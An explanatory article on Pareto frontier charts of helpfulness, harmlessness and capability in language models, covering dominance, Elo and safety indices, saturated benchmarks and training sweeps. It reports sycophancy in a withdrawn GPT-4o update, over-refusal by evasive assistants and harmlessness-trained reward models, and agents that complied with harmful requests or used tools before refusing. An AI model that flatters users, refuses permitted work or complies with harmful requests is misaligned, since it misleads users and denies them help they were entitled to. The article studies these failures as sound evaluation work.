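# Charts of the trade-off between helpfulness, harmlessness and capability in AI models, and how they mislead

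## What is a trade-off frontier between AI models?

An option is on the trade-off frontier if no other option in the comparison matches it on every quality and beats it on at least one. Moving from one option on the frontier to another therefore means gaining on some quality and losing on a different one. Investors draw such frontiers for return against risk, and engineers for performance against fuel consumption. AI researchers and developers draw them for language models, with each point on the chart standing for one model. The axes are most often helpfulness and harmlessness, and some charts add a measure of capability.

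A developer can use the chart when deciding which model to release. Training usually produces several candidates, or versions that could go out to users, because staff vary the data, the rewards and the length of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one updated model, and then checked that candidate for safety, behaviour and helpfulness. The training used several reward signals, which are numerical ratings of the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. A different weighting would have produced a different candidate, probably better in some respects and worse in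 others.

### The three objectives, and why they conflict

An objective is a quality that the developer wants to maximise. Helpfulness and harmlessness became a standard pair through *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria for an AI assistant. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, and does so concisely. A harmless assistant, roughly, declines to help with unethical requests and avoids offensive language. Capability is what the model is able to do, such as solve mathematics or programming problems. It differs from helpfulness because a model may be able to write a program but refuse to, or may make a clear attempt and get the program wrong.

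Researchers have often left these definitions loose on purpose. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, and the researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, most simply because a model can avoid all harm by refusing every request, which makes it useless. *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know". It also describes a milder, real case, in which an earlier assistant by the same group often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable query. The researchers traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Conversely, when the group trained models only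 to be helpful, testers found it far easier to provoke them into harmful output.

It is less clear how deep the conflict goes. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some were trained on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone and some on both. Those trained on both did not consistently come close to those trained on a single objective, which suggests that the two objectives interfere with each other. But the models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness on helpfulness tests designed to trick a model, so a gain on one objective does not always mean a loss on the other. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that part of the conflict comes from the training prompts, which limit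 how well any answer can do on several objectives at once. It reports that its own training method improved average overall reward by 4.6% when the objectives were trained together.

There is less evidence that capability conflicts with helpfulness or harmlessness. "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) reports "an almost-categorical no" on whether this kind of training damages a large model's abilities. A developer's candidate models can still differ in capability, because their training recipes differ or because the developer deliberately blocked some abilities. Whether the three objectives trade off therefore depends on the particular group of candidates, and one has to check their scores to find out.

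### Dominance, the front and weighted sums

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) traces the idea of dominance to the 1896 work of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom the front is named.

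In symbols, let X be the set of candidates, and let f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x) be the scores of candidate x on helpfulness, harmlessness and capability, with higher always better. Then x dominates y when

fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one j,

and the Pareto front is

F = { x in X : no y in X dominates x }.

Specialists call the solutions themselves the Pareto set and their positions on the chart the Pareto front. The distinction doesn't matter for a handful of named models, so "front" or "frontier" can refer to either.

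A weighted sum is the other common way to compare candidates. It multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The weights determine how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 and harmlessness 0.25, gaining one point of helpfulness makes up for losing two points of harmlessness.

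A person can rule out dominated candidates without deciding how much each objective matters. Any scoring rule whose result rises when one objective rises and the others stay the same will rank a dominating candidate above the one it dominates. This includes every weighted sum whose weights are all above zero. Two people who disagree about how much harmlessness matters can therefore still agree to drop a dominated candidate, provided they agree that these are the right objectives and trust the scores.

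### Five invented candidates

The following scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100. They describe no real models.

| Candidate (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Q | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| R | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| M | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 65 |

To find the front by hand, take each candidate and ask whether any other row is at least as good in all three columns.

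To dominate P, a candidate would need to score at least 80 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Q scores below 80 on harmlessness, R on helpfulness, and M and D on both, so P is on the front. Q and R are on the front for the same reason: only Q scores at least 80 on both helpfulness and capability, and only R scores at least 80 on both harmlessness and capability.

M is on the front even though it doesn't score 80 in any column. A candidate that dominated M would need at least 68 in every column, but P, Q and R each have a 50 somewhere, and D has 65 throughout. D is not on the front, because M dominates it by scoring three points higher in every column.

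The front is therefore P, Q, R and M. Only M dominates D, so D would be on the front if the developer had never trained M. M is easy to overlook because it looks dominated in every chart that shows only two of the three objectives, and no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

### Three uses for the same kind of chart

The tutorial *Visualization in Multiobjective Optimization* (Filipič and Tušar, 2020) lists analyzing solutions, supporting decisions and analyzing algorithm performance among the purposes of such charts. With language models, people use them to compare training methods, compare released products, and choose which of their own candidate models to release.

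Research papers mostly use frontiers to compare training methods. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, trained models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with five weights between 0.2 and 0.8. It plotted the models' harmlessness against their helpfulness to obtain a frontier for each method, and reported that its own method gave the more favourable trade-off. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee and Cho (2026) compared frontiers for up to three objectives. They trained a single model that takes the desired trade-off as part of its prompt. It reached the best frontier on most of their tasks and used the least training compute among the methods compared. Because the researchers don't have to release a model, they look at which frontier as a whole lies further out, and a reader learns little about whether any one model on it is fit for the public.

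A buyer comparing released products has a different problem, because the models come from different companies and each buyer can pick a different one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models from many companies, introduced a Safety Index in December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It charted the index against a measure of intelligence to help users and decision-makers find the most appropriate model for their use. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would get the highest score. The index therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. This is a sensible fix for the severe harms the index covers, but it means that the safety axis already includes the firm's choice about how much to value refusing harmful requests relative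 to answering harmless ones.

A developer usually chooses one model to release to everyone who uses its product, and OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update shows how that choice can go wrong. In April 2025, the updated model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later called the launch "the wrong call". Its pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice, so a frontier chart built from the scores it had would have made the update look good.

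Sometimes a developer can choose more than one point on the frontier. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic thus gave up some capability only in the version for the general public. This works only if the developer can tell the two groups of users apart.

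### Choosing among the candidates on the front

In the invented example, the front removes one of the five candidates, and the definition of dominance doesn't rank the remaining four. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) treat this as the normal situation in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of methods for supporting such decisions. An algorithm produces a set of solutions, and the people responsible (the "decision-makers") then have to analyse the set and choose from it. More objectives tend to make the set larger. With five objectives, it can contain hundreds of solutions, though the decision-maker often wants only one.

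Weights would rank the models, but choosing them requires the judgement that the front leaves open. With weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.2 for capability, P comes first with 74, followed by Q with 71, M with 68 and R with 65. If the weights for helpfulness and capability are swapped, R comes first with 74 and P falls to 65. The ranking changes only because capability now counts for more and helpfulness for less, and no measurement of the models can show which weighting is right.

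Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue against fixing the weights before training. Engineers who do so are guessing at the results, since doubling the weight on an objective may not double how much of it they get. They are also making a decision about other people's priorities, which Hayes and colleagues think engineers should not make when the stakes are high. Osika and colleagues add that a single score loses information. In the example, P, Q and R all score 70 with equal weights, so the score doesn't show that Q is the one with a harmlessness of 50.

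Still, explicit weights can be inspected, and a developer that combines several reward signals in training has to weight them somehow. The objection to explicit weights is strongest when a developer sets them once and stops there. A developer can instead train under several weightings and compare the resulting scores before choosing. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose, which is another reason to show them the options first.

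A model on the front isn't necessarily good. A model that refuses everything would be on the front if it had the highest harmlessness score, because no other candidate could match that score. A candidate on the front can also be a worse choice than one off it. Someone who cares mainly about capability, and sets the weights at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, would score P at 59 and the dominated D at 65. R scores 77 and is a better choice than either, but between P and D that person should prefer D, even though only P is on the front.

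Osika and colleagues mention another criticism from the literature, that Pareto optimality does not ensure fairness. The scores measure how much of each quality a candidate has, but not who gains or loses by it. In the examples Osika and colleagues give, the decision-maker may be one person with a mandate, a committee of stakeholders or a city council. When a company releases a language model, the company normally chooses on behalf of users who, as Lee and Cho point out, want different trade-offs.

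## What do the axes of a helpfulness, harmlessness and capability chart measure?

Each axis of a frontier chart shows the results of a test, and a reader who doesn't know which test can't tell whether a gap between two models is trivial or disqualifying. In the five-candidate example, P scores 80 on harmlessness and Q scores 50. If those invented numbers are the percentage of harmful requests that each model refuses, Q helps with 50 out of 100 and P with 20. If they are Elo scores, people comparing the two models' answers would judge P's answer to be less harmful only about 54% of the time.

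### Elo scores and Anthropic's 2022 chart

Elo scores come from chess, where they turn the results of games into a rating for each player. With language models, the game is a comparison: a person sees answers from two models and picks the more helpful one, or the less harmful one. Researchers then fit a rating to each model so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model wins:

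win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give a win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes none of the predictions. An Elo axis therefore has no meaningful zero, and a model rated 200 isn't twice as harmless as one rated 100. This doesn't affect the Pareto front, because dominance depends only on which of two scores is higher. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a floor, a minimum score that every model must reach, because the model with the highest harmlessness rating could still help with most harmful requests if the others in the comparison do too.

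*Constitutional AI* contains an influential chart that plots models' helpfulness against their harmlessness, both as Elo scores. The models each have 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Anthropic's researchers trained some of them on human ratings of helpfulness alone and some on human ratings of both. They trained the rest with the paper's new method, in which an AI model judges harmlessness by a short list of written principles. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with the new method were less harmful.

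Each curve on the chart follows a training run, although it looks like a frontier. Points further to the right are later snapshots of the same model. The curve shows how the model changes as training goes on, not what happens when a developer changes the balance between two objectives. Anthropic could in principle have released any snapshot, but some may be worse than a later one on both objectives.

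The harmlessness axis also reflects evasiveness, because the crowdworkers who compared the answers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless ones. The paper gives this instruction as the reason why the models trained to be both helpful and harmless didn't differ more in harmlessness from those trained only to be helpful. A model could therefore score higher on harmlessness by engaging with the user, which most people would count as helpfulness. The instruction fitted the researchers' aim of building an assistant that explains its refusals, but it also favoured their new method over the older one, which had produced evasive models. If the crowdworkers had ignored evasiveness, the older models might have scored higher, reducing the new method's lead. The chart can't show by how much, and its error bars are on a separate chart.

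### A safety index plotted against an intelligence index

Artificial Analysis built its Safety Index from percentages, which have a meaningful zero. Four of the index's five evaluations adapt public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The firm developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold when a user tries common tricks to get around them. According to Scale Labs, FORTRESS tests a model's safeguards against misuse that threatens national security or public safety. It also tests for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. OR-Bench also tests for over-refusal.

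Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a "refusal-weighted mean", so models that behave differently can get the same score. Suppose that refusals count for two thirds and answers for one third (these weights are invented). A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refuses 75% and answers 90% would also score 80 and appear at the same height on the chart, although it helps with two and a half times as many harmful requests.

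The kind of mean also affects the ranking. With the invented weights, an ordinary average would give a model that refuses everything a score of 67, higher than the score of a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean is zero when either share is zero, so it would put the model that refuses everything at the bottom.

Artificial Analysis published two charts with intelligence on one axis. "Safety Index vs. Intelligence" plots the combined score, and "Refusal Rate vs. Intelligence" plots only refusals of harmful requests. The charts are most useful together, because a model that scores high on refusals but noticeably lower on the index is probably refusing many harmless requests too.

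The points on these charts don't all represent the same kind of system. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' online services, where a developer can add filters that block requests before they reach the model or block its answers afterwards. The firm ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect harmful requests or answers. This suits its aim of simulating what a motivated attacker could do with each model, because an attacker who downloads a model has no reason to install a filter. But a company that runs an open-weight model behind a filter would get a safer system than the model's point on the chart suggests. A gap between closed and open-weight models also doesn't show that one group had better safety training.

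The index is also designed to cover only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. It does not yet measure sycophancy, which is planned for future versions, so a model like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would lose no points for being sycophantic.

### Helpfulness as an average of different abilities

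A single score for helpfulness or harmlessness can average over abilities that move in opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova's *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* gives an example. They took six small language models, three sizes each from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, and trained each one on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds each time, to produce 54 reward models.

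The tests asked whether a reward model gives its highest score to the best of two or more answers. Tanwar and Atanasova counted tests of chat and reasoning as helpfulness and tests of safety as harmlessness. These are some of the helpfulness results, in per cent correct:

| Helpfulness test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (Hard) | 96 | 16 | 94 |
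| MT-Bench (Easy) | 79 | 36 | 72 |
| LLMBar (Neighbor), adversarial | 23 | 74 | 21 |
| LLMBar (Manual), adversarial | 21 | 65 | 21 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 51 | 44 | 50 |

The harmlessness-trained models scored about seven points lower on helpfulness on average, but no typical test shows a gap of that size. They scored 80 points lower on AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of following instructions, and 51 points higher on an adversarial test, where the worse answer looks helpful but isn't. A developer who replaced a few of the easy tests with adversarial ones could therefore put the harmlessness-trained models ahead on a "helpfulness" axis without changing any model.

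Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. LLMBar and AlpacaEval present pairs of answers, so guessing would be right half the time, but both groups of models score far below that on some tests. A preference for plainer answers could also explain the results. It would lead a reward model to choose wrongly when the better answer is fuller, and correctly when the worse answer is polished but off the point. This preference would raise scores on some tests without providing much defence against deception.

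The harmlessness tests contain a similar split. On a test called XSTest, the harmlessness-trained models favoured refusal almost regardless of the request. They preferred the refusal 99% of the time when a request deserved it, and preferred the answer only 6% of the time when a request sounded dangerous but deserved an answer.

The table also shows where training on both objectives falls short. On helpfulness tests, the models trained on both did about as well on average as those trained on helpfulness alone, but they did not match the harmlessness-trained models' success on the adversarial tests. To measure this, the study took the items that at least one of the two specialised models got right and calculated the share that the model trained on both also got right, which it calls "retention". Retention was 57% for helpfulness tests and 62% for harmlessness tests, with a low of 24% on the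 adversarial LLMBar test in the third row.

Part of the cause appears to lie inside the models. Nearly half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both, though these shared neurons made up less than 5% of all neurons. Copying the shared neurons' activity into a model trained on both goals shifted its judgements in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-trained or a harmlessness-trained model. This is good evidence of a real conflict in small reward models, but weaker evidence about large assistants, which have far more neurons to divide between the two goals and which write answers instead of scoring them.

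### Capability as a benefit and a hazard

A higher score on the capability axis is normally treated as better. The Artificial Analysis charts use the Intelligence Index for this axis, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 5 of the index in October. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter. The general quarter includes 5% for not making up answers when the model doesn't know (hallucinating). Many people would regard that as honesty, which the 2021 proposal for AI assistants listed beside helpfulness and harmlessness. So the capability axis includes a little of what might be counted as safety on another chart.

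A bigger difficulty is that some abilities are dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). If a chart included both versions and counted the hacking test towards capability, the version trained without the material would score lower on that axis. Its harmlessness score might not change if that axis counts refusals, because a model can refuse equally often before and after it loses a skill. If the two versions were also equally helpful, the one with more hacking skill would then look better overall than the one Moonshot deliberately made safer.

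Researchers sometimes put such tests on the safety axis instead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and inverted the score so that more correct answers meant less safety. Both placements can be reasonable. Hacking skill is useful to a company that wants a model to find the holes in its own network, but it is a risk when a developer releases the same model to millions of strangers. A chart that includes the skill in a general capability score counts it only as a benefit.

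Whether a higher score is better also depends on the axis. The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. If a chart plots this index unaltered on the vertical axis and capability on the horizontal axis, the best corner is the lower right rather than the upper right.

Moonshot's change was also small compared with the model's overall progress. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the hacking test, and the new one was still far more skilled at hacking after losing 9.5 points. Comparing the new model with and without the precaution would show the 9.5-point drop but not the increase since the previous model.

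### What a single try leaves out

For most axes, the tester puts each question to the model once and reports the share of successes. Two models with the same score can behave very differently. One might always answer the same 90 out of 100 questions correctly and always fail the other ten, while another has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly at each attempt. Both score 90%, but if the tester asks each question five times and counts only those answered correctly every time, the first still scores 90% and the second about 59%.

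Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants. A chart of the single-try scores would show five nearly perfect models, but a business that wants to let a model work unattended needs the consistent score.

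An attacker can repeat a harmful request and needs only one success. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested how often 15 open-weight models complied with repeated harmful requests while working as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times per model in an environment cut off from the internet, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, these figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

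The increase would have been larger if every request had had the same chance of success. At 44.2% per try, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 95% of the time. So MiniMax's model must be fairly consistent, repeatedly complying with some requests and refusing others. This pattern can help developers find what the weak spots have in common, but an average over single tries doesn't show it.

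The test's refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases a model took an action with its tools before refusing. A test that checked only the final message would have counted those cases as refusals.

Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate of the 15. That is compatible with its 81% on the hacking test, because the compliance rate measures willingness and the hacking test measures ability. Ability deserves at least as much attention in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

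### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. This happens to safety tests as well as capability tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages for *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* mark both safety benchmarks as saturated. *XSTest* has 450 prompts, and its page lists results for 81 models. *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, so each answer changes a model's score by one percentage point.

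A saturated axis can change which candidates are on the front. Suppose the developer of the five invented candidates measures harmlessness with a test so easy that all five score 99. Only helpfulness and capability now separate them. Q scores 80 on both. No other candidate scores higher on either, and each scores lower on at least one. Q therefore dominates all the others and is alone on the front, although it was the least harmless of the five on the harder test. If P happened to score 99 and Q 98, P would return to the front because of a single answer.

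Test-makers replace tests that have become saturated, which changes what the axis measures. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index dropped saturated questions from one of its components and added two new benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists well-known tests such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 as "legacy evaluations". With the new version, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model, at 46.

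The gap may be wider because the old tests were too easy to show a difference that was already there, or because the new mix happens to reward what the leading closed models do best. Private questions could also matter. Artificial Analysis bases 60% of the new index on tests with private questions or withheld answers, and a model that saw public test questions during training loses that advantage on private ones. The announcement doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In any case, charts drawn with versions 4 and 5 have different horizontal axes, so a point's movement from one to the other doesn't show that the model changed.

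### Do safety scores track capability?

If a safety score rises mainly because models become more capable, the two axes of a chart of safety against capability measure nearly the same thing. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" when such scores are used to present an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

To test for it, they collected the scores of several dozen models on twelve capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. Among chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety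 test, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Test | What it measures | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two models | 0.62 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
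| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Weapons proxy, biology | lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are capability tests, although they are labelled as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

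MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what frontier charts call helpfulness. If one of them supplies the helpfulness axis and an ordinary benchmark supplies the capability axis, a chart with three objectives may measure little more than two. The strong negative correlation for the weapons proxy is almost inevitable, since a model that knows more biology will know more hazardous biology. The one for sycophancy is an empirical finding that, among these models, the more capable ones deferred more to the user.

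The analysis is of limited use for choosing between candidate models. The models it covered ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, so the rankings reflected large differences in capability. A developer's candidates are usually the same size and share much of their training, so their scores on a benchmark such as TruthfulQA may differ for other reasons. A high correlation with capability also does not make a property unimportant. Ren and colleagues take it to mean that the property will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, which is an argument about where researchers should focus their effort.

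In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently, so a chart's choice of refusal test may matter more than whether it has a refusal axis. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, with reasoning tests agreeing with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report with a new model, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

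For agents, the evidence on how capability relates to safety is mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models resort to dangerous capabilities when acting as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. These results needn't contradict *Safetywashing*, whose tests of behaviour also had low or negative correlations with capability. More capable models are better at knowing what is right, but capability is less closely connected to whether they do it.

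Even on a single test, the answer can depend on how the tester adds up the results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct):

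F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. So whether safety appears to track capability can depend on which metric is used, even when the models' answers are the same.

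A model can also score as safe because it is too weak to complete a harmful task. AgentHarm, another of the four, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and scores them by how little of each task they complete, whether or not they refuse. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest among 18 models. It is a small model that got only 30% on a science test where guessing gives 25%, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. It may have refused most of the AgentHarm tasks or tried and failed, and its score would be the same either way.

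Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that wasn't there. Among the first seven models they tested, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer choosing among five candidates has even fewer points for judging whether two axes conflict.

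## Do the plotted models show the real limit of what training can reach?

A frontier chart shows the best trade-offs only among the models that someone has trained and plotted. In the five-candidate example, P, Q, R and M are on the front, but another month of work might produce a sixth candidate that dominates all of them. The chart looks the same whether these four points are close to the limit of what training can reach or far from it. How close they are depends largely on how the developer produced the models.

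### How researchers produce a frontier

Researchers usually choose a starting model, training data for each objective and a series of weightings for the objectives. They train one copy of the model for each weighting, test every copy on each objective and plot the results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, call the result an "empirical front" and treat it as an approximation of the true Pareto front. The accuracy of the approximation depends on which weightings researchers try and which training method they use.

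*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* reports a typical sweep, run to test a training method called RACO. The researchers used BeaverTails, a dataset of paired answers to sensitive prompts, with labels marking which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the other. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have their own loss, a number that falls as the model's preferences match the labels more closely. The gradient of each loss shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce it.

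The simplest way to train for both objectives is to add their gradients, each multiplied by its weight. When the gradients conflict, a step that reduces the weighted total loss can make one objective worse. RACO adjusts each step towards a direction that helps whichever objective would otherwise gain least. It also limits the adjustment so that an objective with a low weight, such as 0.2, can't dominate training.

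The researchers set the weight on helpfulness to 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 and gave harmlessness the remainder. They started from four models with about 4 billion parameters each: a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model that already followed instructions, and one from each family that did not. They compared RACO with the simple weighted sum and with AMoPO, an earlier method that adapts the weights during training. Three methods, five weights and four starting models make 60 points.

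The axes show scores from two models released with BeaverTails, one for helpfulness and one for harm, with the sign of the harm score reversed so that higher is better. RACO's frontiers generally lay further out than those of the other methods. With two of the four starting models, RACO was the only method that consistently improved both objectives. At high harmlessness weights, however, its models were slightly less harmless and much more helpful than their rivals, so neither was better on both axes.

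The researchers also had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it preferred RACO's answers in 53% to 77% of cases, depending on the starting model and the rival method. At lower helpfulness weights, RACO lost several comparisons, with its answers preferred in as few as 43% of cases. Its advantage is therefore clearest where training gave the least weight to harmlessness.

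The same starting model, data and weights gave three different frontiers. Wherever RACO's curve is further out, the other two fall short of what the model could have reached, and RACO's curve may fall short too. The researchers prove that their method settles at a point where no small change to the model would improve both losses. They add that this point is not necessarily Pareto optimal, because a large change might still improve both. Their proof also assumes that each step uses the full dataset, while the actual training used small batches.

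### Merged models and other training methods

Some researchers train one model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then merge them by averaging their parameters in different proportions. Each proportion gives another point on the chart, so they don't have to train a separate model for each weighting.

Li and colleagues compared merging with two kinds of training, using the model Mistral-7B and helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One kind trains on the weighted sum of the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other, their own P-GAPO, scales the gradients to equal length before weighting them, so that an objective doesn't get more influence just because its gradient is larger. Both kinds of training produced frontiers that completely dominated the one from merging. A developer relying on merged models would have seen a harsher trade-off than the same starting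 model required.

P-GAPO did better than weighted rewards at the two balanced weights, while weighted rewards did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. A developer could combine the best points from both methods to get a frontier further out than either one's. But the scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so a method could score higher by exploiting those models' flaws. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge some of their models, but not the ones on these frontiers.

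*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) offers less evidence about helpfulness. Its method, PAMA, replaces a compute-heavy calculation over all of a model's parameters with one that depends only on the number of objectives. The largest test, on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, paired harmlessness with answer length, and a longer answer isn't necessarily more helpful. PAMA improved both rewards more steadily than the two comparison methods. But the paper plots each reward over training and doesn't vary the weights given to the rewards, so the results don't form a frontier.

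PAMA's mathematical guarantee is also local. He and Maghsudi prove that it reaches a "Pareto stationary" point, which they describe as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That description holds only for small changes. Li and colleagues note that a stationary point may not be Pareto optimal.

### Why no weights select M

Even a perfect training method can miss good candidates if it relies on weights. In the five-candidate example, M scores 68 on every objective, so its weighted sum is 68 whatever the weights are. The sums for the other three candidates on the front are:

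S(P) = 80w₁ + 80w₂ + 50w₃ = 80 − 30w₃

S(Q) = 80w₁ + 50w₂ + 80w₃ = 80 − 30w₂

S(R) = 50w₁ + 80w₂ + 80w₃ = 80 − 30w₁

The second form of each line follows because the weights add up to 1. The winner is the candidate whose weak objective has the smallest weight. The smallest of three weights can't be more than one third, so the winner always scores at least 80 − 10 = 70. Averaging gives the same result. P, Q and R average 70 on each objective, so their weighted sums also average 70, and at least one of those sums must be 70 or more.

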